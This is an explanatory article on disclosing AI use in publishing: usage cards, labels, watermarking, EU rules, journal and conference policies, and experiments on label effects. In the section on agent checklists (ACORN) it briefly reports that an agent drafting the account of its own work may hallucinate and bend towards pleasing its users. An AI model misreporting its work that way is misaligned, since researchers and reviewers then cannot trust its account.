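# Disclosing the use of AI in published content: usage cards, labels and their effects

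## What does it mean to disclose the use of AI?

Disclosing the use of AI means telling other people that an AI system helped make a text, image, recording or piece of research. Scientific journals ask authors to do it, social media platforms ask uploaders, and since 2 August 2026 European Union law has required it for some kinds of content. The practice is only a few years old. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several journal papers named the chatbot as a co-author, as Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock note in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026). Most publishers then barred AI systems from authorship, and guidelines instead required human authors to describe what the systems had done.

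The word "disclosure" covers several things, which come from different parties with different knowledge. An invented news article helps to distinguish them. A reporter on a regional newspaper covers a town council's vote to close a swimming pool. A chatbot writes a first draft from her notes, and she corrects and reworks it. The photograph of the meeting is too narrow for the page, so the picture editor uses an AI image tool to widen it, and the tool fills the new strip with two rows of spectators who were never there. A translation program then translates the finished article for the paper's edition in a second language.

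### Four kinds of signal

The reporter can write a usage disclosure, a statement by an author or publisher that AI had a part in making the work, with or without details. She knows her own part best, including which tool she used, what she used it for, and which figures she checked against the council's minutes. AI Usage Cards' *AI Ethics and Documentation in Academic Research*, a guide for researchers, advises authors to give the tool, the task, the stage of the project and the checks afterwards, because readers learn almost nothing from "AI helped". An AI usage card is a structured form for recording these details. But the statement depends on the reporter's honesty and memory, and she may not know what happened to the photograph.

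A label is a short notice or icon beside the content, such as "AI-generated", that a person can see or hear without special tools. The newspaper can add one based on what its staff have told it. A social media platform where someone shares the article knows less, and has to rely on what the uploader says, any marks its software can read in the file, and its software's estimate of whether AI was used. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found 18 platforms with rules on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 13 of them also describe their own techniques for identifying it.

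The company that makes the tool adds machine-readable marking, which is a signal in or attached to the output, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that software can detect. The toolmaker can be sure that its system produced or altered the file, but it does not know what the picture editor wanted or what anybody did with the file afterwards. The mark should not identify the editor either, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), marking concerns how content came about and not who created it. The Commission also does not allow the hidden mark to replace a visible label where the law requires one, since ordinary readers cannot perceive the mark.

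Detection after the fact needs no cooperation from anyone involved. A reader, editor or platform runs software over the finished work, and the software estimates how likely it is that AI made it. The estimate can go wrong in both directions. The researchers behind *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study on image labels, asked their participants which error was worse, a generated image without a label or an authentic one wrongly labelled as AI. For text, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI in research, warns of false alarms on formal academic writing, heavily edited text and the prose of non-native speakers, and describes a move among researchers from detection towards disclosure and accountability. (European rules also use "detection" for software that reads a toolmaker's mark back out of a file. That is a different operation, because the toolmaker has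 left something to find.)

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is the provider, and whoever uses the system professionally is the deployer. In the example, the newspaper is the deployer. The reporter does not count as a separate deployer because she works under the newspaper's instructions. A platform that only carries the article is neither a provider nor a deployer.

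When an article has no notice about AI use, readers can't tell why. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation draft for research articles, lists four things an author's silence can currently mean: the author used no AI, used it in ways that seemed too minor to mention, used it substantially without saying so, or never thought about disclosure.

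### What disclosure is for

Lawmakers are mostly concerned about deception. The European Commission says the European rules are meant to reduce impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in information generally. For example, a reader who sees the invented spectators filling the public gallery will conclude that the vote drew a crowd, and a label on the picture gives that reader a reason to doubt it.

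Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, collect from the literature three other reasons for researchers to disclose AI use: disclosure stops them from taking credit for a machine's work, lets others evaluate a manuscript critically, and helps editors apply their journal's rules. Disclosure helps with critical evaluation because AI systems have typical faults. A language model may fabricate facts and references, so a reader who knows that a chatbot drafted the council story can check its figures and quotations first. The same reader would check the translated edition for shifts of meaning.

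Credit looks like the weakest of these reasons when AI only polishes the language. Hosseini and colleagues, who used to favour mandatory disclosure, now argue that such help is becoming too minor for anyone to expect an acknowledgement. Their argument does not extend to AI that writes new passages.

Disclosure is also supposed to establish who is responsible for the content, and a tool cannot be responsible. Resnik and colleagues hold that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, are capable of having moral duties, and had a duty relevant to the act. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but is not capable of having moral duties, while the parent who was supposed to be watching may meet all three conditions. Resnik and colleagues compare today's AI research agents to the child, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower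 bar for moral agency. If they are right, naming the chatbot at the foot of the council story does not establish who is responsible for it.

A notice can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The common statement that the authors used ChatGPT to improve the readability of the text openly credits the tool. But as Hosseini and colleagues point out, it is nearly useless for evaluation because it doesn't identify which passages the tool changed or which author used it. *AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the card, describes two further gaps. Authors may acknowledge the AI and accept responsibility for the work although nobody has checked the output, so errors remain. Or they may acknowledge the AI and check its output, but if nobody takes responsibility for problems, readers use the work at their own risk.

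Under European law, by contrast, a newspaper need not label an AI-drafted article on a matter of public interest if a human has reviewed its substance and a person or company holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Readers of the swimming pool story could then find out whom to hold accountable, but would not learn about the chatbot. The exception covers only text, so it would not apply to the photograph.

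Different purposes can also call for disclosure to different audiences. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors disclose all their AI use to journal editors, and disclose it to readers in proportion to the risk that it influenced the science. An editor enforcing a policy needs the full record, including minor uses, such as correcting punctuation, that readers probably do not need to know about.

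A "Made with AI" label does not by itself show whether content is true. David Rand, a professor at MIT who studies misinformation, told MIT Sloan that much AI-generated content is not misleading and much misleading content is not AI-generated. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which Rand co-wrote, therefore distinguishes process-based labels, which explain how someone made the content, from harm-based labels, which warn that the content could mislead. People still take process-based labels as a hint about whether content is misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on generated images made participants more sceptical of true claims that the images illustrated.

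### From assisted to generated

Most of the practical difficulty in disclosing AI use lies in describing how much the AI did. A program may correct a reporter's spelling, rewrite paragraphs she has already written, or draft the whole article from her notes. "AI-generated" usually means that an AI system produced most of the work, and "AI-assisted" that a person made it with some help from AI, but rules and studies put the boundary in different places.

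The ends cause little argument. The European Commission exempts spelling and grammar correction from machine-readable marking, Weaver and colleagues would generally exempt it from disclosure in research articles, and neither treats a complete generated draft as a minor matter. Rewriting is where they and others part ways:

- The Commission wants a mark on text that a system has paraphrased in ways that change style, structure and meaning.
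- Hosseini and colleagues count improvements to style and readability as mere assistance, which authors should be free not to mention.
- Many medical journals ask authors to disclose AI use when they "revise" or "edit" but not when they check grammar, according to Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, who finds the criteria unclear.
- The publisher Sage goes by the type of tool. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* reports that it requires disclosure for generative tools such as ChatGPT and not for assistive ones such as Grammarly.

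Sage's rule is the easiest to apply but gives the oddest results. It requires disclosure from an author who asks ChatGPT to fix commas, but not from one whose assistive program recasts whole sentences. Hosseini and colleagues concede that assistance shades gradually into writing, but they think the line is still workable because a system delivers what its user requests, such as better grammar. This seems too confident. They acknowledge in their own notes that revision can introduce errors and biases, and a writer can ask for a little more readability twenty times. Weaver and colleagues try to account for such repeated requests by counting the cumulative effect of many small uses. They propose asking whether a reviewer or reader from the same discipline would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand the research or judge its reliability. The answer will vary by field. Language editing,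 in their example, may be substantive in philosophy and routine elsewhere.

The photograph is even harder to classify. In the Commission's lists of examples, filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions needs no mark, but inserting people in a way that changes its meaning does. The picture editor's single request both changed the proportions and added people. Whether those people change the picture's meaning depends on what the gallery means to someone reading about that vote, and the toolmaker, who has to apply the mark, is badly placed to judge. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, lists background extension as a borderline case and argues that the question should be whether AI materially changes the "communicative status" of the content.

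Translation is hard to place on the scale because the program writes every word of the translated text but, if it works properly, contributes none of the ideas. Weaver and colleagues list translation as a separate task from drafting and editing. The Commission exempts translated text from marking, reasoning that the meaning stays the same. Yet it cites a translated article as an example of text that needs no visible label because a human reviewed it, which suggests that an unreviewed translation could need one.

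Labelling text as either human-written or AI-generated misleads readers, because much of it falls in between. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of disclosure in news, cites evidence that readers who see a plain "AI-generated" label assume that no human had any input, which would be false of a reporter's reworked draft. The experts who drafted the voluntary European code on labelling initially separated "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. They dropped this distinction from the final version, according to the law firm Freshfields, though the code still offers separate optional icons for fully generated and modified content, plus a basic one. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) replaces the single scale with separate ratings for matters such as how far AI restructured the text, how much it contributed to the ideas and how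 thoroughly a human reviewed the result.

Writers and readers also disagree about how much AI use calls for disclosure. The vignette study *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary in described cases of AI-assisted writing. Both groups thought it more necessary as the AI's involvement grew. When the writer's use of AI was less deliberate, readers saw more need for disclosure but writers saw less.

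### How an experiment isolates the effect of a notice

If readers trust labelled articles less than unlabelled ones, the label may be the cause, but the labelled articles may also be duller or come from worse newspapers. To separate these explanations, researchers show everyone the same swimming pool story and randomly choose who sees it with a notice about the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, trust in the press and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the notice must be the cause.

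Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on 3,223 Americans in October 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, drawn from a set of 14. One group saw the post without a label, and the other four saw it with a label describing the content as AI-generated, artificial, manipulated or false. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated their belief in the post's central claim. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a seventh of the typical spread in answers. A second experiment, with 4,356 people, used labels that described the image's origin, warned that it could mislead, or did both, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each part.

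The choice of comparison also matters. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared persuasive messages labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The human-expert label shows whether a change comes from naming an AI or from naming any author at all. The messages were about equally persuasive under all three conditions.

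These results may not hold for notices with a different format from the one the researchers tested. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites earlier findings that wording and layout shape how people understand a label. Wittenberg and colleagues also recorded what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do on a real platform. Because the content never changes, the design cannot show whether AI-drafted articles are worse than others, or whether the reporter would have used the chatbot differently if she had known from the start that she would have to disclose it.

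## What is an AI usage card, and what does it ask?

By January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, major AI conferences were giving authors conflicting instructions. The largest conference in computational linguistics asked authors to acknowledge AI assistance, while the International Conference on Machine Learning barred language models from that year's submissions. Jan Philip Wahle, Terry Ruas, Saif Mohammad, Norman Meuschke and Bela Gipp, most of them at the University of Göttingen, noted that researchers were using the tools anyway and had no common way to report it. They proposed a standard format, the AI usage card, in a paper published at the Joint Conference on Digital Libraries in June 2023.

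They compare the situation to drug policy, where they think carefully limited permission can work better than a ban because it brings the activity into the open. They do not think permission is enough in medicine or law, where a wrong output can lead to a wrong diagnosis or sentence, and they accept that there may be tasks nobody should give to AI.

### Transparency, integrity and accountability

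The card is based on a three-part model of responsible AI use. *Transparency* means authors acknowledge where and how AI contributed, much as they acknowledge a funder. They should keep notes on every use during the project and publish a summary. *Integrity* means people have checked the output for errors, bias, plagiarism, personal information and false claims about individuals. A small team can ask a varied group of people for their views. For larger projects, Wahle and colleagues recommend participatory design, in which members of the groups most affected by a system's bias help assess it. *Accountability* means named people answer for the result and correct it when someone reports a problem.

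Wahle and colleagues compare the three parts to the legs of a three-legged chair and argue for each by describing what happens without it. As already described, nobody checks for errors when integrity is missing, and nobody answers for problems when accountability is missing.

The argument for transparency is weaker. Wahle and colleagues call output "secure" if people have checked it and somebody answers for it, and they do not name a harm that then follows from leaving the AI unmentioned. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that transparency lets others trace which steps AI contributed to and helps authors reflect on which parts of the work are their own. Tracing is useful mainly when the human check was poor, because a reader who does not know AI was used does not know which faults to look for. A reader who trusts the check loses much less by not knowing. The European exemption for newspaper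 text that a human has reviewed also relies on integrity and accountability, and allows the newspaper to leave its use of a chatbot undisclosed.

### The form, step by step

The original card has six blocks:

- **Project details:** the authors, a contact address, the project's name, and each AI model with its version and date of use.
- **Ideation and review:** generating or improving ideas, and finding or comparing literature.
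- **Methodology and experiments:** proposing or improving methods, designing experiments, and looking for patterns in results.
- **Writing and presentation:** drafting, paraphrasing and improving text, figures and tables.
- **Code and data:** writing or improving code, and suggesting, cleaning or relating data.
- **Ethics:** the implications of using AI, the precautions the authors took, and their approval of the output.

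The four middle blocks contain 26 boxes, each for a specific task such as comparing literature or cleaning data. The boxes are based on three kinds of operation. An operation is "new" if the model produces content from little prior material by the author, such as ideas on how to approach a research problem. It is "revise" if the author supplies a substantial part of the ideas, and "compare" if the author supplies two or more pieces of content, such as two definitions of plagiarism.

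The line between "new" and "revise" is as blurry here as the line between generated and assisted content in general. The sample prompt for "revise" is to rephrase a paragraph in an academic voice, shorten it, and add an example of a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies). The added example is new content unless the author already had one in mind.

In the ethics block, authors explain what using AI implies for the project, what they did to limit its errors, and what they did to prevent harm to people. The corresponding authors also confirm that they "verify and agree with" the AI's contributions. The card records integrity through this confirmation, and a single "yes" covers every contribution, whether the AI corrected a comma or generated an experiment. Authors can describe their checks in the free-text fields, but none of the 26 boxes is specifically for checking.

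Authors make the card by answering an online questionnaire. They list the models they used, with dates and versions, and select the areas of work in which they used each one. For each area, they pick the tasks and add details in their own words, such as why they needed the AI or which parts of its output they kept. They finish with the ethics questions, the confirmation and the project details, then receive the card by email with instructions for including it in a paper. Wahle and colleagues say this takes under five minutes. The card comes as a PDF and in formats that software can read (LaTeX, XML, JSON and CSV), so that researchers could later collect many cards and study how a field uses AI.

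### Two published cards

Wahle and colleagues filled in a card for their own paper. They used ChatGPT on 21 January 2023 to gather ideas for the card's name, compare versions of the three-part model, and write a first draft of the abstract, which they did not use. Readers can tell from the card that the published abstract is not ChatGPT's, but not whether ChatGPT suggested the name "AI Usage Cards". The researchers' only answer to the question about preventing harm was that they had documented the suggested content.

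*Citation Amnesia* (2024), a study of how academic fields favour recent literature, includes a later card that is even vaguer. Its contact is Wahle, who led the design of the form. According to the card, the authors used ChatGPT and Gemini in writing and coding, and checked the generated text by hand. But the form allows very short answers, and most of the boxes contain only "Used" or "Not used", so a reader can learn that an AI system generated some of the text, but not which passages.

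### What has changed since 2023

The project's website now describes a simpler card. The University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* lists four sections in the generator: project details, methodology and experiments, writing and presentation, and ethics and limitations. Code, data and literature screening now belong under methodology. The guide no longer sorts tasks into "new", "revise" and "compare", and it emphasizes checking and acknowledging remaining limits much more.

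The University of Göttingen's *AI Usage Cards Examples and Templates* has four detailed sample cards. In one, a team uses GPT-4 to sort 15,000 social media posts into types of misinformation. The team reports that the model classified 93% of English posts correctly but only 82% of Arabic ones, which would matter to anyone comparing the two languages.

The University of Göttingen sets a much lower standard on the generator's home page, where it offers a template with blanks for "specific tools" and "specific function", followed by ready-made assurances that the authors made every effort to use AI transparently and responsibly. A researcher could publish that paragraph without checking anything. The website's own disclosure, the University of Göttingen's *Acknowledgments* (last updated in May 2026), is better, though it is not in card form. The team explains there that it drafts articles with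 models such as Claude and GPT and that a human author checks every factual statement, citation and link. It lists its current tools without version numbers, although it tells researchers in its own guide to record them.

It is unclear how many researchers use the card. The home page has no usage figures, and Wahle's template on the writing platform Overleaf, *AI-Usage-Cards-Template*, has not been updated in about three years.

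### An invented example

This example is invented. Hanna Brandt, a sleep researcher, is reviewing the evidence on whether teenagers sleep longer when school starts later. Her database search returns 2,140 studies. A language model reads the titles and abstracts and keeps the 310 studies that seem to fit her criteria. It then writes the code that combines the studies' results, and finally polishes her English.

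The table shows what Brandt enters in a card instead of just writing "AI was used in this work", which would also be true. Her entries follow the categories of the 2023 form and, as the current guide recommends, include details about checking.

| Part of the card | Brandt's entry | What a reviewer can now check |
|---|---|---|
| Project details | Claude Opus 5.5, through the API and the web interface, 2–20 November 2026. Contact: Hanna Brandt. | Whether the same model sorts a sample of the abstracts in the same way |
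| Literature review (compare) | The model compared 2,140 titles and abstracts with our criteria and rejected 1,830. Two authors read the 310 it kept and a random 200 of those it rejected, and restored three of the 200. The prompt is in Appendix A. | How many relevant studies the model probably missed, and whether the prompt matches the criteria in the paper |
| Coding (new) | The model wrote the script that combines the results. H.B. recalculated five of the 31 study results by hand, and all five matched. The script is in the supplement. | Whether the script runs, and whether the other 26 results are right |
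| Writing (revise) | The model suggested clearer wording for the introduction and discussion. H.B. accepted about half of the suggestions and compared all numbers and citations with her draft. | Whether the new wording claims more than the results support |
| Ethics | Studies that describe school hours in unusual terms may be missing. We gave the model no unpublished or personal data. | Whether the missing studies could change the conclusion |
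| Authors' confirmation | Yes, both authors. | Whom to ask about an error |

The screening entry is the most useful to a reviewer. Three wrongly rejected studies out of 200 is an error rate of 1.5%. If the same rate holds for the 1,630 rejected studies that nobody read, about 24 of those also deserved a closer look, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 70 because the sample is so small. Since the final analysis includes only 31 studies, a reviewer would have good reason to ask Brandt to read the rest. A reviewer who saw only the one-sentence notice would not know that a model had rejected any studies.

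The 2023 form also has no box that fits screening well. The nearest one is for picking out relevant examples from literature the author already knows, and Brandt did not know most of these studies. In the four-section version, she can describe the screening in her own words under methodology.

### Other forms of documentation

The name "usage card" resembles "model card", an older kind of document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. A model's developers write its model card, which covers what the model is for, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it fails. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, documents a dataset, including how its creators collected and processed the data. According to the University of Göttingen's *AI Usage Cards vs Model Cards*, the developer fills in a model card to document the model, while the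 researcher fills in a usage card to document what she did with it. Brandt could learn from a model card how well the model classified text in its developer's tests, but the card could not include the three studies that the model wrongly rejected in her review.

The University of Göttingen's *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* covers ten frameworks, and the usage card is the only one that the user of an AI tool fills in. However, the comparison leaves out several direct competitors.

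Cho, Cho and Shin built Cardwriter, a web tool for academic writing, and describe it in *Three Disclaimers for Safe Disclosure* (2024). Authors tick the stages of writing in which they used AI, choose the model, and tick up to three disclaimers. The first is that they own the rights to the generated text and are accountable for conflicts over it. The second is that they believe the text raises no ethical issues, and the third is that they have inspected it for accuracy and plagiarism. The tool combines the answers into a short paragraph for the paper. Authors who used no AI can declare that too, so readers don't have to infer it from the lack of a disclosure.

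Cardwriter is quicker to complete than the usage card but records much less about checking, because the third disclaimer is a fixed sentence with no room for what the authors inspected or found. If they leave a disclaimer unticked, the tool omits the sentence. A reader would have to know the template to notice that nobody had vouched for the accuracy of the text.

Other forms borrow from the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of roles such as "methodology" and "writing – original draft" that journals use to show what each human author did. One is the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which the librarian Kari Weaver developed in 2024. The University of Waterloo's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* explains that authors append a brief statement to their work based on the activities in which they used AI. Another is the Generative AI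 Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), which Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy* lists as an extension of CRediT. GAIDeT treats AI use as delegation. In Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, its developers explain that authors state which task they handed over, at which stage of the research, and how they used the result, and that they remain responsible.

At least some institutions use GAIDeT. KNUTD's *Generative AI usage policy*, from a journal at a university in Kyiv, recommends the GAIDeT generator to authors. The CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure* adapts GAIDeT for the City University of New York.

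None of these forms requires authors to identify which passages involved AI, and the card in *Citation Amnesia* doesn't identify them. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* would let authors describe AI's role paragraph by paragraph and record whether the prompts and intermediate drafts are still available to inspect.

### Honesty, memory and the evidence so far

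The reliability of a usage card depends on the person who fills it in. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that their process requires honesty from everyone involved, and the makers of the other forms make similar admissions. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, which introduces a toolkit for writing attribution statements, says that voluntary disclosure works on the honor system. Cho and colleagues point out that readers and editors would have to inspect the AI company's server logs to establish whether an author had used AI. Brandt's reviewer can rerun her script but cannot tell whether two people read the 200 abstracts. If Brandt also asked the model why the studies disagree and left that off the card, the reviewer could not detect the omission from the rest of the card.

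Honest authors can also forget what AI contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote texts and developed ideas with AI, then tried a week later to recall which parts were their own. They often got it wrong, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Research papers take months, so a card filled in on the day of submission is likely to have gaps. The University of Göttingen's *How to Use AI Usage Cards in Overleaf* advises teams to put one person in charge of the card and to update it as they work.

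Wahle and colleagues do not report testing whether a card helps anyone judge a paper. The closest evidence comes from a study of DAISY, a similar form designed by Ahmetoglu and colleagues. Authors rate AI's part in six activities, from ideas to proofreading, as none, low, medium or high. They also add notes on tools and checks, and receive a statement they can edit. In the study, 31 academics each chose one of their own papers and wrote a disclosure for it, first unaided and then with the form. The researchers scored every statement on six elements: the tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, for what purpose, how much, and who is responsible. The average rose from 1.90 elements in the unaided statements to 4.42 in those produced with the form.

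The starting score was low even though participants had just read a definition of disclosure that named five of the six elements. The share who said where in the paper they had used AI rose from about one in six to about four in five with the form. One participant's unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits with ChatGPT. After completing the form, the same person also reported using AI to draft or rewrite some text and to generate or revise several figures or tables.

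That participant's second statement is good evidence that structured questions can prompt authors to disclose uses they would otherwise leave out. The average scores are weaker evidence, because everyone used the form second, after already thinking about the task once, and because the form's questions cover most of the elements that the researchers counted. Nobody checked the statements against what the participants had done. No reader or reviewer took part, so the study cannot show whether the fuller statements helped them. Other experiments address how much detail readers want.

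### Agents that make their own decisions

The 26 boxes of the original card suit a researcher who asks a chatbot for one thing at a time and decides what to do with each answer. They suit AI agents less well, because agents carry out long chains of actions without supervision. If Brandt had told an agent to search the literature, screen it, analyse the data and draft the paper, she would have ticked boxes in four of the six blocks, but her card would not have shown who chose the method of analysis or how many other methods the agent had tried first.

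Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, tested a form for disclosing AI's share of the work in AI-led research. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and the human co-authors had to estimate AI's share at four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. For each stage they chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions were rated at least 95% AI in all four stages.

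All of those 253 papers came with a disclosure, but in 142 of them the organisers' software could not find a match for at least one cited work. A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated, but the result fits Wahle and colleagues' warning about transparency without integrity. The bands are also hard to interpret, because it is unclear what 95% of a hypothesis would be.

The most developed attempt at a form for agents is a checklist from November 2026. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, worry that because agents can run many analyses quickly, researchers can more easily report only the one they like. Their checklist has 17 core items and five optional ones. Researchers record the instructions they gave, which decisions the agent made and which the humans made, where the humans disagreed with the agent and why, what they verified, and how much freedom they had in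 choosing the analysis. They can also link to anonymised transcripts of their conversations with the agent.

The agent writes the first draft of the checklist from its own working history, and the researchers correct and approve it. This should help with forgetting, since the history contains steps that no human watched. But the agent is then the first to describe its own work, and Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek warn that AI models hallucinate and bend towards pleasing their users. A researcher who did not follow the work closely enough to describe it may not notice what the draft leaves out. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek have not yet tested how accurate such drafts are. Their own disclosure is at least more specific than the first usage card was, since they state that the agent came up with the name ACORN.

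Even an accurate record would not show whether authors understand their own paper. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible authors must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim they contribute, which he calls authorial warrant. He separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which the model's output helps determine what the paper claims. The same task, such as collecting candidate references, can be either. It is routine if the author judges each source herself and does not assume that the list is complete, but cognitive if the model's list settles which studies count, as it did for the 1,630 abstracts that Brandt never read.

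Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the result in a way that suits the task, even if the author could not produce it from scratch. Brandt's sample of 200 and her five recalculations are evaluations of this kind. But she could recalculate five study results without knowing why the script gives some studies more weight than others. A reviewer who wanted to know whether she could defend that weighting would have to ask her.

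## What must researchers tell journals and conferences?

What Hanna Brandt must say about the model depends on where she submits her paper. Many medical journals follow the recommendations on authorship and reporting from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals in all fields, and large publishers add their own rules. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose organisers can change the rules every year.

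The strictest rules of 2023 did not last. Even the ban at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors use a model to polish their own sentences. By 2025 ICML had dropped the ban and instead held authors responsible for everything in their papers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) was milder at its 2023 conference. It exempted help with language, asked authors to explain heavier uses, and added a question about AI assistants to its submission checklist. The *Science* journals reversed their own ban in November 2023. According to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, authors could use language models if they said so in the cover letter and the acknowledgements and gave details in the methods section.

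### The current rules

Most journals and conferences now permit the use of AI and ask for a statement about it. COPE (2023) issued its position in February of that year, and it is the oldest still in use. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, including a part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*. Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. Springer Nature sets out its rules in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, and a summary, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), dates them to August.

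infoDOCKET's *New Wiley Guidelines Give Researchers Clear Path Forward in Responsible AI Use* (2025) dates Wiley's guidelines to October 2025, and Enago's *Wiley AI Guidelines* reproduces their wording on editing. The last row of the table covers the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Body and version | What triggers disclosure | What is exempt | Where it goes and what it contains |
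|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Any use of AI in producing the submitted work | Nothing clearly | Cover letter and paper: which tool, how and why. Writing help goes in the acknowledgements; data collection, analysis and figures go in the methods |
| COPE, February 2023 | Use in writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | Nothing | Methods or a similar section: which tool and how |
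| Elsevier, June 2026 | Substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation; translation; choosing or generating references | Basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation; assistive technology for disabled authors | Separate declaration just before the references: tool, purpose and oversight. Research uses go in the methods |
| Springer Nature, August 2026 | Use of generative AI, including for copy editing | Nothing clearly | Declaration at the end of the paper, with research uses in the methods: tool version, dates, prompts and extent of use |
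| Wiley, October 2025 | Substantial editing, development or translation | Spelling, grammar and "general editing" | In the manuscript |
| ICLR 2027 | Depends on the task; ICLR publishes a list | Depends on the task | Mandatory section outside the page limit, and the submission form |

The ICMJE and Springer Nature rows are marked "nothing clearly" because both bodies' guidance can be misread. In *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE describes spell-checking with AI as "generally viewed as acceptable", but in the same passage it asks authors to disclose "if and how" they used AI. A hurried author could easily take "acceptable" to mean that spell-checking need not be disclosed.

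Springer Nature used to tell authors, in an earlier version of its guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, that they did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing. It now tells them that they do. The current guidance also sorts uses into green, amber and red. Polishing the language is green, where the statement that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency" reads more like encouragement than a requirement. Extensive copy editing is amber, and is permitted only if disclosed. An author who looks only at the colours will therefore get a different answer from one who reads the questions and answers below them.

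Springer Nature also asks authors to declare tool versions, dates, prompts and the extent of AI's contribution. This is far more detail than most authors will expect, and it comes close to a completed usage card. Elsevier's recommended wording has blanks only for the tool and the reason for using it.

### One paper under three policies

Suppose Brandt's first language is German and, instead of accepting occasional suggestions, she has the model rewrite every paragraph. Her draft contains the sentence "We could not find that a later start improves the sleep in all schools." The model turns it into "Later start times did not consistently improve sleep." The English is better, but the claim has changed slightly, from a failure to find something to a finding that the effect was inconsistent. She checks the numbers and citations against her draft, finds nothing wrong, and leaves the sentence in.

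**Elsevier.** Brandt has to declare her use of the model because it changed the structure of her sentences. She uses the recommended wording, saying that she used the tool to improve her English, "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and takes full responsibility. Elsevier asks authors to document the extent of their oversight, but a reader cannot tell from "as needed" whether anyone compared the two versions of the altered sentence. Elsevier also asks her to keep a separate record, such as prompts, outputs and tracked changes. Editors may ask to see this record and could find the altered claim there.

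**Wiley.** Whether Brandt must disclose depends on whether the model "substantially" edited her paper or did "general editing". Rewriting every paragraph sounds substantial. She could honestly call it general editing because she asked only for better English, but disclosing would be safer.

**NeurIPS.** The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Under the rules in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, humans must substantially write the final paper, and AI may do only copy editing or similar peripheral changes. Authors must also state how they used AI and attest that they kept to the rule. If Brandt wrote a position paper on school hours in the same way, the organisers might well decide that the model had done more than copy editing. Her honest statement would then be the evidence against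 her. (The conference's main programme has a different policy.)

A declaration makes the rewrite acceptable at Elsevier, may be unnecessary at Wiley, and could lead to the paper's rejection at NeurIPS. The policies differ even though language help is one of the least controversial uses of AI in research. Mirończuk cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions.

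Hosseini and colleagues oppose compulsory disclosure of such help because they worry that declarations will increase bias against non-native English speakers. They also think it is impractical, perhaps impossible, to specify which parts of a heavily edited text came from AI. They would offer a voluntary checkbox at submission. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, argues for broader requirements and points out that an exemption for copy editing is hard to police because it leaves the decision to the author.

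Brandt's altered sentence supports one of Gray's points, that an author can believe a model only fixed her English when it also changed what she claims. But a general declaration about readability would not lead a reader to the altered sentence, and it may make the reader think less of her. Comparing the two versions before submission, as Mirończuk recommends for language editing, would catch the error.

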